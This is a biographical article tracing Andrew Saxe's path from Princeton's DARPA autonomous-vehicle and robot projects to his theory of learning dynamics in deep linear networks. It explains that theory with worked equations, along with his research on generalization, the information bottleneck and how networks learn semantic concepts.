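# Andrew Saxe: career and research from Princeton to University College London

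## Background, and engineering at Princeton (to 2008)

Andrew Saxe is Professor of Theoretical Neuroscience and Machine Learning at University College London (UCL). His staff profile, the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Andrew Saxe*, lists him as joint group leader at two UCL institutes: the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit (the Gatsby Unit), a centre for theory, and the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre for Neural Circuits and Behaviour (SWC), where neuroscientists run experiments. He aims to build a mathematical toolkit for describing learning in the brain and mind, according to CIFAR's *Andrew Saxe*, a biography from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. Most of his theory concerns artificial neural networks, which are computer models partly inspired by the brain.

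Saxe's first publications were about robots, but since his doctorate he has studied what changes inside a many-layered network as it learns, and in what order. In *Précis of Deep linear neural networks*, a summary of his doctoral thesis, Saxe (2019) asked which changes among neurons make a person or an animal better at a task. He proposed that much of the answer lies in the brain's depth, meaning its arrangement in successive layers. In the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Andrew Saxe joins GCNU and SWC as Joint Group Leader* (2021), he said that neuroscience appeals to a theorist because "the basic concepts are still up for grabs."

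### How a neural network learns

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the products and passes on the result, usually after applying a simple nonlinear function. The first layer receives the input, such as the brightness of every pixel in a picture of a handwritten letter, and the last layer gives the answer. The answer depends on the weights, which typically start as small random numbers, so an untrained network's answers are useless.

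Training improves them by gradient descent. The programmer supplies examples with the right answers and a measure of error *E*, often the squared difference between the network's output and the right answer, added up over all the examples. For each weight *w*, the computer works out how steeply *E* would rise if *w* grew slightly. It then moves the weight a small step the other way:

new *w* = old *w* − *η* × (slope of *E* with respect to *w*)

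The learning rate, *η*, sets the size of the step. The computer repeats this for all the weights, often many thousands of times. The term "learning dynamics" refers to how the weights, the errors and the network's internal representations change during training.

Depth complicates the dynamics of learning because a middle layer connects directly only to its neighbours, not to the input or output, so the slope for any one weight depends on the weights in the other layers. Saxe describes this structure as both the strength and the weakness of deep networks. Each layer can solve a manageable part of a hard problem and pass the result on, but learning is often slow and very uneven. He illustrates this with a five-layer network learning to recognise handwritten characters. He also notes that the brain has the same kind of structure, with perhaps ten stages in the visual cortex alone. At Stanford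 he would study the problem using deep linear networks, a simplified kind whose learning he could describe with exact equations.

### Prospect Eleven

Saxe graduated summa cum laude from Princeton University in the class of 2008 with a BSE in electrical engineering. He spent much of his time there working on self-driving vehicles as a member of the student group Princeton Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (PAVE).

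The group grew out of a race for driverless vehicles run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. In 2004 DARPA offered $1 million for the vehicle that could cover a desert course of more than 150 miles the fastest, but no entry got beyond about seven miles. DARPA announced a second Grand Challenge for October 2005, with a $2 million prize and a ten-hour limit, and some Princeton undergraduates led by Ben Klaber went to see Alain Kornhauser, a professor of operations research and financial engineering. "They were able to convince me that it was their idea," Kornhauser recalled in The Daily Princetonian's *Self-driving car makes semifinals*, and he agreed to help on the understanding that the project belonged to the students. The Daily Princetonian's *Students compete in car contest* (2005) reported that members worked an average of 15 hours a week on it that spring,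 and sometimes as many as 40. Saxe joined in his first year at the university and was one of seven students who spent the summer of 2005 working on the vehicle.

Prospect Eleven was a GMC Canyon pickup that General Motors had donated after its windshield was damaged in transport. The students fitted motors to the steering and the brake, took over the electronic throttle, and replaced the back seats with two ordinary computers. PBS's *Meet the Teams* puts the budget at $125,000 over 18 months, including travel and summer stipends. Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, the leading teams, had spent roughly twenty times as much, according to The Daily Princetonian.

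That money was not enough for a laser scanner, which measures distance by timing reflected light, so the truck's only obstacle sensor was a stereo camera on the hood. Saxe and four others wrote the team's paper for DARPA, *DARPA Grand Challenge 2005 Technical Paper* (Atreya, Cattle and colleagues, 2005), which described the advantages of using a camera. A camera sends out no signal, so an enemy cannot detect it and many vehicles can use cameras side by side without interference. Dirt on the lens leaves holes in the depth picture but does not create phantom obstacles. These are fair points, although the team also had a motive to favor the camera because it could not afford a laser.

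A stereo camera gets distance from the gap between two lenses. Both take a picture at the same instant, and an object appears at slightly different horizontal positions in the two pictures. Software finds matching pixels and measures the shift, which engineers call the disparity. The nearer the object, the larger the shift:

*Z* = *f* × *B* / *d*

where *Z* is the distance to the object, *B* the separation of the lenses, *f* the focal length (in pixels) and *d* the disparity. Suppose that *f* × *B* comes to 100 for some camera, with distances in metres. A disparity of 20 pixels then means an object 5 metres away, and a mistake of one pixel shifts the estimate by only about a quarter of a metre. At 20 metres the disparity is 5 pixels, and the same mistake can put the object at 25 metres, or under 17. Accuracy therefore falls off quickly with range. The method also needs something to match: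 a smooth or badly lit surface offers few distinctive pixels.

Prospect Eleven could reliably detect obstacles at 50 feet (about 15 metres) across a 70-degree field of view. It generally missed obstacles lower than 30 centimetres until they were very close. The students planned for a top speed of 40 miles an hour, at which the car would cover 15 metres in less than a second.

The software looked for points that stood out from the plane of the ground and grouped them into obstacles. A tracking program kept a list of these obstacles, used the truck's motion to predict where each should appear next, and matched new sightings to old ones, which made the positions more accurate. Twenty times a second, another program combined the obstacles with the boundaries of the course, worked out which ground ahead was passable, and chose a steering angle and a speed. It did no planning beyond that, and Atreya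 and colleagues acknowledged that it would not be able to handle some terrain.

When DARPA officials visited in May 2005, the truck followed its GPS route but failed to avoid several trash cans, and they made Princeton an alternate. It drove flawlessly during a second visit in August. At the semifinals in California, it had three good runs out of five. The other two showed that its software was unreliable, but the last run was within two minutes of the course record. DARPA chose 23 of the 43 semifinalists for the final and seeded Princeton tenth.

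On October 8, 2005, in Primm, Nevada, Prospect Eleven passed the eight-mile mark on schedule. At about 9.5 miles (published figures run from 9.3 to 9.6), the steering became unstable and the run ended. Princeton Autonomous Vehicle Engineering's *2005 Grand Challenge* explains that the cause was a memory leak, a fault in which a program holds on to data it no longer needs. The tracking code did not delete every reference to obstacles the truck had already passed, and thousands of them piled up until the computers could not keep pace. The distance was a record for the truck and further than any vehicle had gone in 2004.

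The students fixed the leak by changing one line of code in three places. In November they took the truck back to the desert, where it drove most of the 2005 course by itself, including the winding Beer Bottle Pass at night, and did much the same on the 2004 course. People still had to steer it around mud and ruts that had not been there on race day. The drives are therefore good evidence that the leak had been the main obstacle to a longer run, but not that the truck would have finished the race.

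These results appeared in Saxe's first journal article, *Prospect Eleven* (Atreya et al., 2006), in the *Journal of Field Robotics*. His co-authors were Anand Atreya, Bryan Cattle, Brendan Collins, Benjamin Essenburg, Gordon Franken, Scott Schiffres and Kornhauser.

### The Urban Challenge

DARPA held its next contest in a mock city instead of the desert, and vehicles had to cover 60 miles in under six hours while negotiating lanes, intersections and other traffic. Princeton entered a Ford Escape Hybrid called Prospect Twelve. Saxe was one of 18 student authors of the design paper, in which Atreya, Cattle and colleagues (2007), in *DARPA Urban Challenge Technical Paper*, cited the 2005 leak as their lesson in reliability and promised heavy testing and data logging. The team again relied mainly on cameras, this time with some radar. Prospect Twelve was one of 35 semifinalists from an original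 field of 89, but DARPA did not pick it as one of the 11 finalists. According to Princeton Autonomous Vehicle Engineering's *Projects*, the failure exposed several weaknesses in the system. Saxe also co-wrote, with Kornhauser and five other students, a paper on the vehicle that the team submitted to a journal in 2008.

### Kratos

In his final year, Saxe worked on a much smaller machine called Kratos, a three-wheeled robot weighing about 200 pounds. Nine undergraduates designed and built it in a single semester for the 2008 Intelligent Ground Vehicle Competition, which required robots to follow painted lanes on grass and navigate between GPS points past fences, cones and trash bins. Robert Schapire, a computer science professor, advised the team, which budgeted $6,000 and spent $5,520.

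*Kratos*, the team's design paper (Baldassano, Benjamin and colleagues, 2008), lists Saxe under state estimation, which means working out from imperfect sensors where the robot is, which way it faces and how fast it is moving. Kratos carried a GPS receiver accurate to 0.6 metres, a digital compass, and counters on the axles that registered wheel movements as small as a tenth of a millimetre. It needed all three because GPS gives poor headings at low speed and can drop out, a compass points to magnetic rather than true north, and wheels slip.

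The standard tool for combining such readings is the Kalman filter. It predicts the robot's state from the last estimate and the laws of motion, then corrects the prediction when a measurement arrives. For a single quantity the correction is

new estimate = prediction + *K* × (measurement − prediction), with *K* = *P* / (*P* + *R*)

where *P* is the variance (the squared uncertainty) of the prediction and *R* that of the measurement. If the prediction is good to 0.3 metres and the GPS to 0.6, then *P* is 0.09, *R* is 0.36 and *K* is 0.2, so the estimate moves a fifth of the way towards the GPS reading. A vaguer prediction would move further.

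Kratos did this for six quantities at once: two coordinates, the heading, the speeds of the two wheels, and the offset between the compass and the GPS heading. Magnetic north differs from true north by an amount that varies from place to place, and the filter estimated the correction as the robot drove.

A plain Kalman filter assumes that all relationships are straight lines, but a turning robot's equations contain sines and cosines. Engineers often use the extended Kalman filter instead, which replaces each curve with a straight line at the current estimate. The Princeton team used a newer variant, the square root central difference Kalman filter. It runs a few carefully chosen sample points through the true equations and calculates the new average and spread from the results, which captures some of the curvature that a straight line misses. The "square root" refers to a way of storing the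 uncertainties that prevents rounding errors from producing impossible values, such as a negative variance. Baldassano and colleagues expected the extra accuracy to make the robot safer and more reliable. They showed sample traces from the filter but no direct comparison with the extended Kalman filter.

Kratos's vision system, which was Christopher Baldassano's area, used rules the students wrote by hand. It counted two points as an obstacle if one lay almost directly above the other, with a height difference between 0.3 and 0.5 metres and a depth difference of less than 0.3 metres. For lanes, the software picked out white or yellow pixels in stripes of about the right width and fitted curves through them. Kratos had no neural network, which would have had to learn such filters from examples.

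The robot came third overall among 47 teams and won the prize for best newcomer. It placed fourth in the GPS challenge and sixth in lane-following. Its only first place was in design, which the judges decided on the technical paper, an oral presentation and an inspection of the robot, according to Princeton Autonomous Vehicle Engineering's *Princeton team finishes successful in 2008 Intelligent Ground Vehicle Competition*. These results suggest that the engineering was stronger than the driving, and the team's own account of the faults supports this. *Kratos* (2009), a conference paper that Saxe wrote with Baldassano, Franken, Jonathan Mayer and Derrick Yu, reported that the robot planned safe paths through complicated obstacle fields but tended to brush the obstacles because its steering cut the corners on turns. The lane detector made significant errors when only a short stretch of line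 was visible or when the light changed.

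## Doctoral work at Stanford (to 2015)

Saxe went from Princeton to Stanford University, where he earned a master's degree and a doctorate, both in electrical engineering. CIFAR dates his National Defense Science and Engineering Graduate Fellowship to 2010. This US Department of Defense award covers education costs for three years and provides a monthly stipend, according to UMBC's *Shamit Patel wins National Defense Science and Engineering Graduate Fellowship*. Saxe also held a Stanford Graduate Fellowship.

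Published lists of Saxe's doctoral advisers differ. His UCL biography, on the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's site, names Jay McClelland, Surya Ganguli, Andrew Ng and Christoph Schreiner. Stanford's record of his thesis, *Deep linear neural networks* (Saxe, 2015), lists McClelland as primary adviser, along with Ng and Krishna Shenoy. The Blavatnik Awards' 2025 profile, *Andrew M. Saxe*, names only McClelland. The Stanford record probably lists his formal committee, and the biography the people who guided his research.

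Few of them were engineers. McClelland is a psychologist who, with David Rumelhart, led the group behind *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), a two-volume work that explained perception, memory and language through large numbers of simple units working at the same time. McClelland explains in *James L. (Jay) McClelland* that, on this view, learning is the adjustment of the connections between units. Ganguli earned his PhD in string theory before moving to neuroscience and applied physics, according to Stanford Law School's *Surya Ganguli*. Ng, a computer scientist, was developing algorithms that find useful features in unlabelled data. Schreiner studies the auditory cortex, and Shenoy worked on how the brain controls movement and on devices that read its signals.

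### One algorithm for three senses

A neuron's receptive field is the pattern of input it responds to. In the primary visual cortex, the first cortical stage of vision, many neurons respond to an edge at a particular angle in one small part of the scene. By 2011 researchers had found several unsupervised algorithms, which learn without being given the right answers, that developed similar edge detectors from photographs of nature. But researchers had mostly used a different algorithm for each phenomenon. The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle had proposed in the 1970s that the whole sensory cortex works in much the same way. In the 2011 paper *Unsupervised learning models of primary cortical receptive fields and receptive field plasticity*, Saxe, Bhand and colleagues, working with Ng's group, asked whether a single algorithm could account for sight, hearing and touch.

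They tried five methods. Independent component analysis splits a signal into statistically independent parts, and sparse coding rebuilds each input from as few features as possible. A sparse autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input with few active units, and a restricted Boltzmann machine does something similar with probabilities. K-means sorts inputs into clusters. For each method, they first ran the data through a rough model of the sense organ and then "whitened" it, which removes correlations between inputs and gives them all the same variance.

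The team used patches from ten outdoor photographs for vision and a mixture of natural sounds and speech for hearing. For touch, they had to collect their own data. Volunteers in blue latex gloves grasped objects dusted with white powder, which marked the gloves at the points of contact. The proportions of different grips matched those in a study of macaques living in semi-free conditions. The team collected 1,248 grasps, each of which took about four minutes to record.

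All five methods broadly matched recordings from animals. The visual features resembled those of macaque neurons in length and in how narrowly they were tuned to an angle. As in monkeys, most touch features stayed within a single finger, and those on the palm were larger. The sound features matched several measurements from cats, some of them from Schreiner's laboratory. However, none of the five methods produced the round "blob" fields that some visual neurons have, and in all five the model's auditory neurons responded best to slow changes in sound, whereas real ones respond best to an intermediate rate.

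The team then changed the inputs to imitate experiments that had altered what animals saw, heard or felt. Kittens that wear goggles showing only one orientation grow up with more neurons than usual tuned to it, and rats raised with a pulsing tone have more tuned to its frequency. When surgeons joined two fingers of adult owl monkeys, some neurons came to respond to both. The team filtered the photographs, added a tone to the recordings and fused two fingers of the gloves, and every algorithm's responses shifted in the same direction as the animals' had. These tests are the most informative part of the study, because evolution cannot have prepared animals for such artificial conditions. Hunt, Dayan and Goodhill (2013) later applied three sparse coding models to abnormal visual input in *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes*.

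In his thesis summary, Saxe wrote that the comparison covered nine experimental studies and that the quantitative fits of the various methods were indistinguishable. The result supports the idea that one kind of learning could shape all three areas, but it doesn't show which kind, because five different procedures did equally well. All five prefer sparse descriptions, in which only a few features are active at a time, and Saxe and colleagues pointed out that quite different biological mechanisms with the same preference could give the same outcome. The team trained about 60,000 models and reported the best settings for each algorithm and each sense, so the fits were not blind predictions. As a check, they chose the settings on one sense and tested them on the other two, where the fits were slightly worse but had the same pattern.

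### Why study a linear network?

The 2011 models learned one layer of features. Saxe next asked what happens when several layers learn together. Simulations of deep networks often showed long plateaus followed by sudden improvement, and no one had an exact explanation. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) found one for a simplified case in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*.

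They left out the nonlinear function that each unit normally applies. A network with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) then computes

output = *W*₂ × *W*₁ × input

where *W*₁ and *W*₂ are the tables of weights in its two layers of connections. Multiplying the two tables gives a single table, so a network with no hidden layer could compute exactly the same thing. Extra layers add nothing to what a linear network can represent, and any difference in how it learns must come from depth itself.

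Learning does differ, because the error depends on the product of the weights. In a chain with one unit per layer, the output is *w*₂ × *w*₁ × input, so a small change in *w*₁ has an effect proportional to *w*₂, and vice versa. If both weights are tiny, changing either one barely affects the output, and gradient descent is slow. As each weight grows, it speeds up the growth of the other.

### Splitting the data into modes

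A full network has thousands of weights that all affect one another. Saxe and his co-authors separated them with the singular value decomposition, a standard way of breaking a table of numbers into independent patterns. They applied it to the correlations between inputs and outputs in the training data. Each pattern, or mode, links one combination of inputs to one combination of outputs, and its singular value *s* measures the strength of that link.

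Suppose a network with two whitened inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, should learn to output 2.5*x*₁ + 1.5*x*₂ and 1.5*x*₁ + 2.5*x*₂. Inputs of 1 and 1 should then give outputs of 4 and 4, and inputs of 1 and −1 should give outputs of 1 and −1. The task therefore has two modes: both inputs together, which the network should multiply by 4, and the difference between the inputs, which it should multiply by 1. Every other input is a mixture of these two.

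With suitable starting weights, each mode behaves like the chain of single units. Let *p* be its strength in the first layer of weights and *q* its strength in the second, so that the network has so far learned a strength of *a* = *pq*. Gradient descent in very small steps gives

*τ* d*p*/d*t* = *q*(*s* − *pq*) and *τ* d*q*/d*t* = *p*(*s* − *pq*)

where *t* is training time and *τ* is a constant that is larger when the learning rate is smaller. If *p* and *q* start equal they stay equal, and the two equations combine into one:

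*τ* d*a*/d*t* = 2*a*(*s* − *a*)

The factor *a* keeps learning slow at the start, when the network knows almost nothing of the mode. The factor (*s* − *a*) slows it again at the end, when little error remains. Progress is fastest halfway, at *a* = *s*/2, and the curve of *a* against time has the shape of an S. The exact solution, for a starting value *a*₀, is

*a*(*t*) = *s* e^(2*st*/*τ*) / (e^(2*st*/*τ*) − 1 + *s*/*a*₀)

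From this one can work out when the network has learned half of a mode:

*t* = (*τ*/2*s*) × ln((*s* − *a*₀)/*a*₀)

If *τ* = 1 and both modes of the example start at 0.001, the formula gives ln(3999)/8, or about 1.04, for *s* = 4 and ln(999)/2, or about 3.45, for *s* = 1. When the strong mode is half learned, the weak one has reached less than one per cent of its final strength.

In a network without a hidden layer, *a* instead rises at once and levels off, following *a* = *s*(1 − e^(−*t*/*τ*)) if it starts from zero. The strength *s* affects the height of this curve but not its timing, so both modes reach half their final height at *t* = *τ* ln 2, or about 0.69*τ*. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli compared the shallow and deep curves in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018), which applied the theory to how children acquire concepts.

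| Time at which a mode is half learned (*τ* = 1) | *s* = 4 | *s* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, starting at 0.001 | 1.04 | 3.45 |
| One hidden layer, starting at 0.000001 | 1.90 | 6.91 |
| No hidden layer, starting from zero | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The solution explains the plateaus. In the first row, the strong mode is 90 per cent complete by about *t* = 1.3, while the weak one does not reach 10 per cent until about 2.4. Between those times the error hardly falls, and someone watching it might conclude that training had finished. Dividing the starting strength by a thousand, as in the middle row, only roughly doubles the times.

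### Assumptions and an objection

The equation for *a* requires white inputs, a small learning rate, and starting weights that are balanced, so that *p* and *q* are equal. The starting weights must also be decoupled, which means that each mode uses its own direction among the hidden units and does not compete with the others. For the S-shape to appear, they must be small as well. Ordinary random weights are not decoupled, so Saxe and colleagues ran simulations from small random weights, on a task with 32 inputs and 1,000 output features. The formula was still a good approximation, although competition between modes delayed learning somewhat.

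Real networks, biological or artificial, are nonlinear, and much of their power comes from this. Saxe conceded the point in his thesis summary but argued that the linear case is "an important prerequisite" for a theory of the nonlinear one, and that linear networks already show many of the complicated learning patterns seen in nonlinear networks. The second argument is better because it can be checked. In the 2013 paper, networks with a common S-shaped nonlinearity (the tanh function) learned the same task along curves similar to those of linear networks. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because tanh is almost a straight line for small signals, so a network that starts with small weights is nearly linear at first. The paper also warned that the agreement probably depended on the task.

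Researchers still use this approach. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) place deep linear networks among the solvable cases that give intuition for real systems. They compare such cases to the harmonic oscillator in physics, the idealised weight on a spring, and call the present understanding of deep learning "primitive". Saxe still teaches the linear network as a starting point, before nonlinear extensions he developed later. In his lecture slides *Models of representation learning dynamics*, Saxe (2025) wrote that there is "little hope for a complete theory with arbitrary nonlinearities".

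### Very deep networks

The 2013 paper also covered networks of any depth. With *L* layers of weights, all starting at equal strength, the equation becomes

*τ* d*a*/d*t* = *L* *a*^(2 − 2/*L*) (*s* − *a*)

Setting *L* = 1 gives the shallow case, and *L* = 2 gives the equation above. As *L* grows, the power of *a* approaches 2, which makes the start even slower when *a* is small. But if the programmer chooses the best learning rate for each depth, the extra delay from depth approaches a finite limit. This limit is inversely proportional to the starting strength, so depth adds little delay when a network begins with strong modes.

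To test this, the authors trained linear networks with 3 to 100 layers of units to recognise handwritten digits, trying twenty learning rates for each depth. Training time levelled off as depth increased, as predicted. The networks were much less accurate than nonlinear ones would have been, but the experiment was meant to measure training speed.

This raised the practical question of how to choose the starting weights. Engineers at the time often drew them at random and scaled them so that signals kept their size on average. Over many layers, however, such weights greatly amplify a few patterns and shrink nearly all the others, and the corrections that gradient descent sends back through the layers shrink in the same way. (If every layer reduced a signal by only a tenth, about 0.003 per cent of it would remain after a hundred layers.) Saxe and his co-authors proposed random orthogonal weights,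 which act like a rotation and preserve the size of every pattern. In the digit task, learning time grew with depth for the scaled random weights but not for the orthogonal ones.

The advantage was modest at around six layers, a typical depth in large applications then. For nonlinear networks, the paper calculated how well signals would travel through 100 layers and found that orthogonal weights worked well if each layer's gain was close to 1, but it did not train those networks. In the abstract of a conference talk, *Hallmarks of Deep Learning in the Brain*, Saxe (2015) described the method as allowing rapid training of very deep nonlinear networks and presented it as an example of engineering benefiting from a scientific theory.

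### The thesis

Saxe's thesis, *Deep linear neural networks: a theory of learning in the brain and mind* (2015), applied these results to the brain. Its last chapter dealt with children's concepts, and another returned to the 2011 study and to critical periods, the phases early in life when experience easily reshapes the sensory cortex.

Engineers had found that deep networks learned faster after "pretraining", in which each layer first learns, without being given right answers, to describe the output of the layer below. In the linear theory, this happens because pretraining leaves the modes strong and decoupled, provided that the main patterns in the inputs match those that matter for the task. Saxe suggested that critical periods do the same for the brain. The proposal offers an explanation of what early plasticity is for, but it rests on an analogy. By 2013 engineers were getting excellent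 results without pretraining, so a deep system does not strictly need it, even if it helps.

Saxe also developed an account of perceptual learning, in which people become much better with practice at simple visual judgements, such as whether a line tilts clockwise or anticlockwise. Neurons at many levels of the visual cortex change during this learning, and experimenters had generally found larger changes at higher levels. This was puzzling because the neurons most sharply tuned to angle are at the lowest level and would seem the best ones to improve.

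Saxe modelled the task with two layers of weights. The lower "representation" layer was already tuned to angles, like the primary visual cortex, and the upper "decision" layer started at zero. He reduced gradient descent in this network to two variables, one for the change in each layer, and showed that the decision layer changes earlier and more than the representation layer.

The equations for *p* and *q* show why. Suppose the lower layer, *p*, starts at 1, the upper layer, *q*, starts at 0, and *s* is 2. The rate of change of *p* is proportional to *q*, so at first the lower layer cannot change, while the upper one grows immediately. The equations also keep *p*² − *q*² constant, here at 1. Learning ends when *pq* = 2, with *p* at about 1.60 and *q* at about 1.25. The upper layer has then changed by about 1.25 and the lower by about 0.60.

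Saxe concluded from this that learning mostly changes the most informative neurons when neurons work in parallel, but the least informative layer when layers work in series. He reported that the model also agreed with findings on how far practice carries over to new positions and on the effect of a task's precision. Much of the evidence on neural tuning had already been published, so here the theory explained known results and did not predict new ones. It also assumes that the brain changes its connections roughly as gradient descent would.

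In 2016 the thesis won a Robert J. Glushko Dissertation Prize. The Cognitive Science Society awards up to five of these a year, each with $10,000 to spend freely, for work that matters to several of the fields that study the mind, according to its *Glushko Dissertation Prize*. Lund University's *Philip Pärnamets recipient of Glushko Dissertation Prize* (2016) lists the other winners that year as Lang Chen, Isabelle Dautriche, Jan Engelmann and Philip Pärnamets, whose subjects ranged from word learning to the origins of trust. Glushko, who funds the prize with Pamela Samuelson, had been a doctoral student of Rumelhart, who worked with McClelland on *Parallel Distributed Processing*.

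## Research posts at Harvard and Oxford (2015 to 2021)

After his doctorate, Saxe moved to Harvard University's Center for Brain Science as a Swartz Fellow in theoretical neuroscience and worked with Haim Sompolinsky. Sompolinsky had trained as a physicist. His early work on spin glasses, magnets with disordered and conflicting internal forces, led him to the theory of neural networks in the 1980s, according to the Kempner Institute's *Haim Sompolinsky*. James Fitzgerald, another Swartz Fellow who later worked with Saxe on a theory of memory, describes the fellowship in Janelia's *James Fitzgerald* as an independent postdoctoral position. Saxe's papers list him at Harvard in October 2017 and at Oxford by October 2018.

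His doctoral equations described how a network fits its training data. At Harvard he began studying generalization, including why very large networks generalize so well.

### When large networks overfit

A network overfits when it learns accidental features of its training examples and does worse on new ones as a result. Some networks avoid this even with far more weights than examples. VGG, a well-known network for recognizing objects in photographs, has 155 million weights and generalizes well after training on 1.2 million images. Advani and Saxe (2017) investigated why in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*.

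Advani and Saxe had a "student" network learn from examples that a "teacher" network produced. The teacher's answers contained random noise, so the student learned some of the noise along with the teacher's rule. In the simplest case, where both networks were linear and had no hidden layer, the researchers could calculate the student's average error on new examples at every moment of training.

Learning again splits into independent patterns, this time patterns in the inputs. Each has a strength *λ*, which measures how much the training inputs vary along it. If the student's weights start at zero, one pattern contributes

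*v* e^(−2*λt*/*τ*) + (*n*/*λ*)(1 − e^(−*λt*/*τ*))²

to the error on new examples, where *v* is the variance of the teacher's weights and *n* that of the noise. The part with *v* is what the student has yet to learn, and it shrinks with time. The part with *n* is the noise it has absorbed, which grows. Because of the division by *λ*, noise does most damage in the weakest patterns, but these are also the slowest to develop.

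With *v* = 1, *n* = 0.2 and *τ* = 1, the error for a pattern with *λ* = 1 falls from 1 to about 0.2 by *t* = 5 and stays there. For a pattern with *λ* = 0.01, the error is still 0.95 at *t* = 5 but eventually rises to 20, far worse than if the student had learned nothing. Early stopping works because ending training at *t* = 5 keeps nearly all the benefit and avoids the harm.

The number of weak patterns depends on *α*, the number of examples divided by the number of weights. For large networks with random inputs, the smallest strength above zero is close to (√*α* − 1)². This is 1 when there are four examples per weight and 0.25 when there are four weights per example. When there are as many examples as weights, it is 0, so some patterns are extremely weak and overfitting is at its worst. Making the network smaller or larger reduces overfitting.

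A network with more weights than examples also has patterns with zero strength, along which the training inputs do not vary. Gradient descent never changes the weights along these patterns, so their starting values add to the error on new examples however long training lasts. Starting with small weights keeps this added error small.

Other researchers had worked out the end point of such training decades earlier, and Advani and Saxe worked out how it proceeds over time. Their exact formula covers only linear networks and unstructured inputs, so they also simulated nonlinear students and teachers and trained networks on handwritten digits. They found the same qualitative behaviour. If training stopped at the best moment, performance kept improving as students got larger, even when they had more hidden units than there were training examples. *Neural Networks* published the work in 2020 with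 Sompolinsky as third author, according to the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Theory of Learning Lab*.

### Do networks generalize because they compress?

Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby had offered a rival explanation in 2017 that was attracting attention. They reported that a network first fits its data and then goes through a "compression" phase, in which its hidden layers lose information about the input. They proposed that compression makes deep networks generalize, and they attributed it to the randomness of ordinary training, which estimates each step from a few examples drawn at random.

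Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, including Advani and the Harvard neuroscientist David Cox, tested these claims in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019), which they had first presented at a 2018 conference. They first ran the original code, in which a small network sorts 4,096 patterns of 12 inputs into two classes. Its units used the tanh function, which levels off at −1 and 1, and the compression phase appeared as reported. The team then switched to the ReLU function, which engineers use more often. It turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. With ReLU, the compression phase vanished.

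The explanation lies in how Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby measured information. A network that adds no noise generally keeps an infinite amount of information about a continuous input, so they sorted each unit's activity into 30 equal bins and measured the information in the bin numbers. If a single tanh unit has one tiny input weight, all its outputs fall into the few bins around zero. As the weight grows, the outputs spread over more bins and the measured information rises. But when the weight is very large, nearly every output is close to −1 or 1 and falls into one of the two end bins, which leaves about one bit of information. Training tends to enlarge weights, so tanh networks appear to compress. A ReLU unit's output has no upper limit, so its measured information keeps rising as the weight grows.

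The team also found no necessary link between compression and generalization. Linear networks that did not compress could generalize well or badly, depending on the number of training examples. Tanh networks trained on 30 per cent of the data overfitted even though they compressed. Removing the randomness from training, by computing each step from all the examples, made little difference to compression. In another test, only 30 of 100 inputs mattered for the task. Information about the other 70 fell while the network was still learning the task, not in a separate phase afterwards.

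Better estimates of information might have revealed compression in the ReLU networks too. Saxe's group had a partial answer to this objection. Three methods of estimation had given similar results, and the group could calculate the information in linear networks exactly after assuming a level of noise. That calculation does not show what a better estimator would find in a ReLU network, though. The evidence on cause is stronger, because the overfitted tanh networks and the training runs without randomness both count against the theory even by its own measure of compression. Saxe and colleagues left open whether the general principle of discarding irrelevant information could still improve networks that have noise built in.

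### Posts and awards at Oxford

Saxe joined Oxford's Department of Experimental Psychology as a postdoctoral researcher with the cognitive neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield. The notice of a talk he gave in May 2019 still lists him in that post. Later that year or soon after, he became a Sir Henry Dale Fellow. He also became an Associate Professor in the department.

The Wellcome Trust and the Royal Society created the Sir Henry Dale Fellowship for postdoctoral scientists ready to lead their own groups. It lasted five years and was usually worth up to about £1.2 million, according to Wellcome's *Sir Henry Dale Fellowships (Closed)*. It covered the fellow's salary, research costs and usually one assistant or technician. Host universities could not expect a fellow to spend over six hours a week on teaching, administration and other duties outside research.

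CIFAR dates the fellowship to 2019, the year Saxe also won the Wellcome-Beit Prize from the Wellcome Trust. CIFAR then made him an Azrieli Global Scholar for 2020 to 2022, in its programme on learning in machines and brains. The University of Oxford reported that he was one of 13 researchers chosen from 184 eligible applications, and the award included mentoring and two years of unrestricted research funding. CIFAR now lists him as a Fellow.

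### How a network learns about living things

In May 2019 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published the theory of children's concepts that Saxe had begun at Stanford with McClelland and Ganguli. The theory applies the exact solutions for deep linear networks to the simple task of naming a given item's properties.

Saxe and colleagues illustrated it with a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The two animals can move, and each item has a property of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. Adding two more properties, "can grow" for all four and "has roots" for the plants, makes the arithmetic simpler. The data then contain four modes. One covers what all living things share and has a strength of √7 (about 2.65). The contrast between animals and plants has a strength of √3 (about 1.73), and the contrasts between bird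 and fish and between tree and flower each have a strength of 1.

Broad distinctions are stronger modes because they involve more items and properties, and a deep network learns stronger modes first. If every mode starts at 0.001 and *τ* = 1, the network has half learned the mode for all living things at about *t* = 1.5, the distinction between animals and plants at 2.2, and the two finer distinctions at 3.5. Each mode follows an S-shaped curve, so learning comes in stages. The paper proved the same ordering for larger sets of items that inherit their properties through an evolutionary tree, with occasional mutations.

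The stages produce some odd mistakes. This is how strongly the network predicts "can fly" once it has fully learned each mode in turn, where 1 means yes and 0 means no:

| Modes learned so far | Canary | Salmon | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All living things | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Animals against plants | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bird against fish | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At first the network does not distinguish between items, and since one in four flies, it predicts a quarter for each. Once it distinguishes animals from plants, its prediction for the salmon rises to a half, although no training example contains a flying fish. Gradient descent reduces the total error as fast as possible, even if a few predictions get worse for a while. In a network with no hidden layer, all the modes grow together, so their contributions for the salmon always cancel and the prediction stays at zero.

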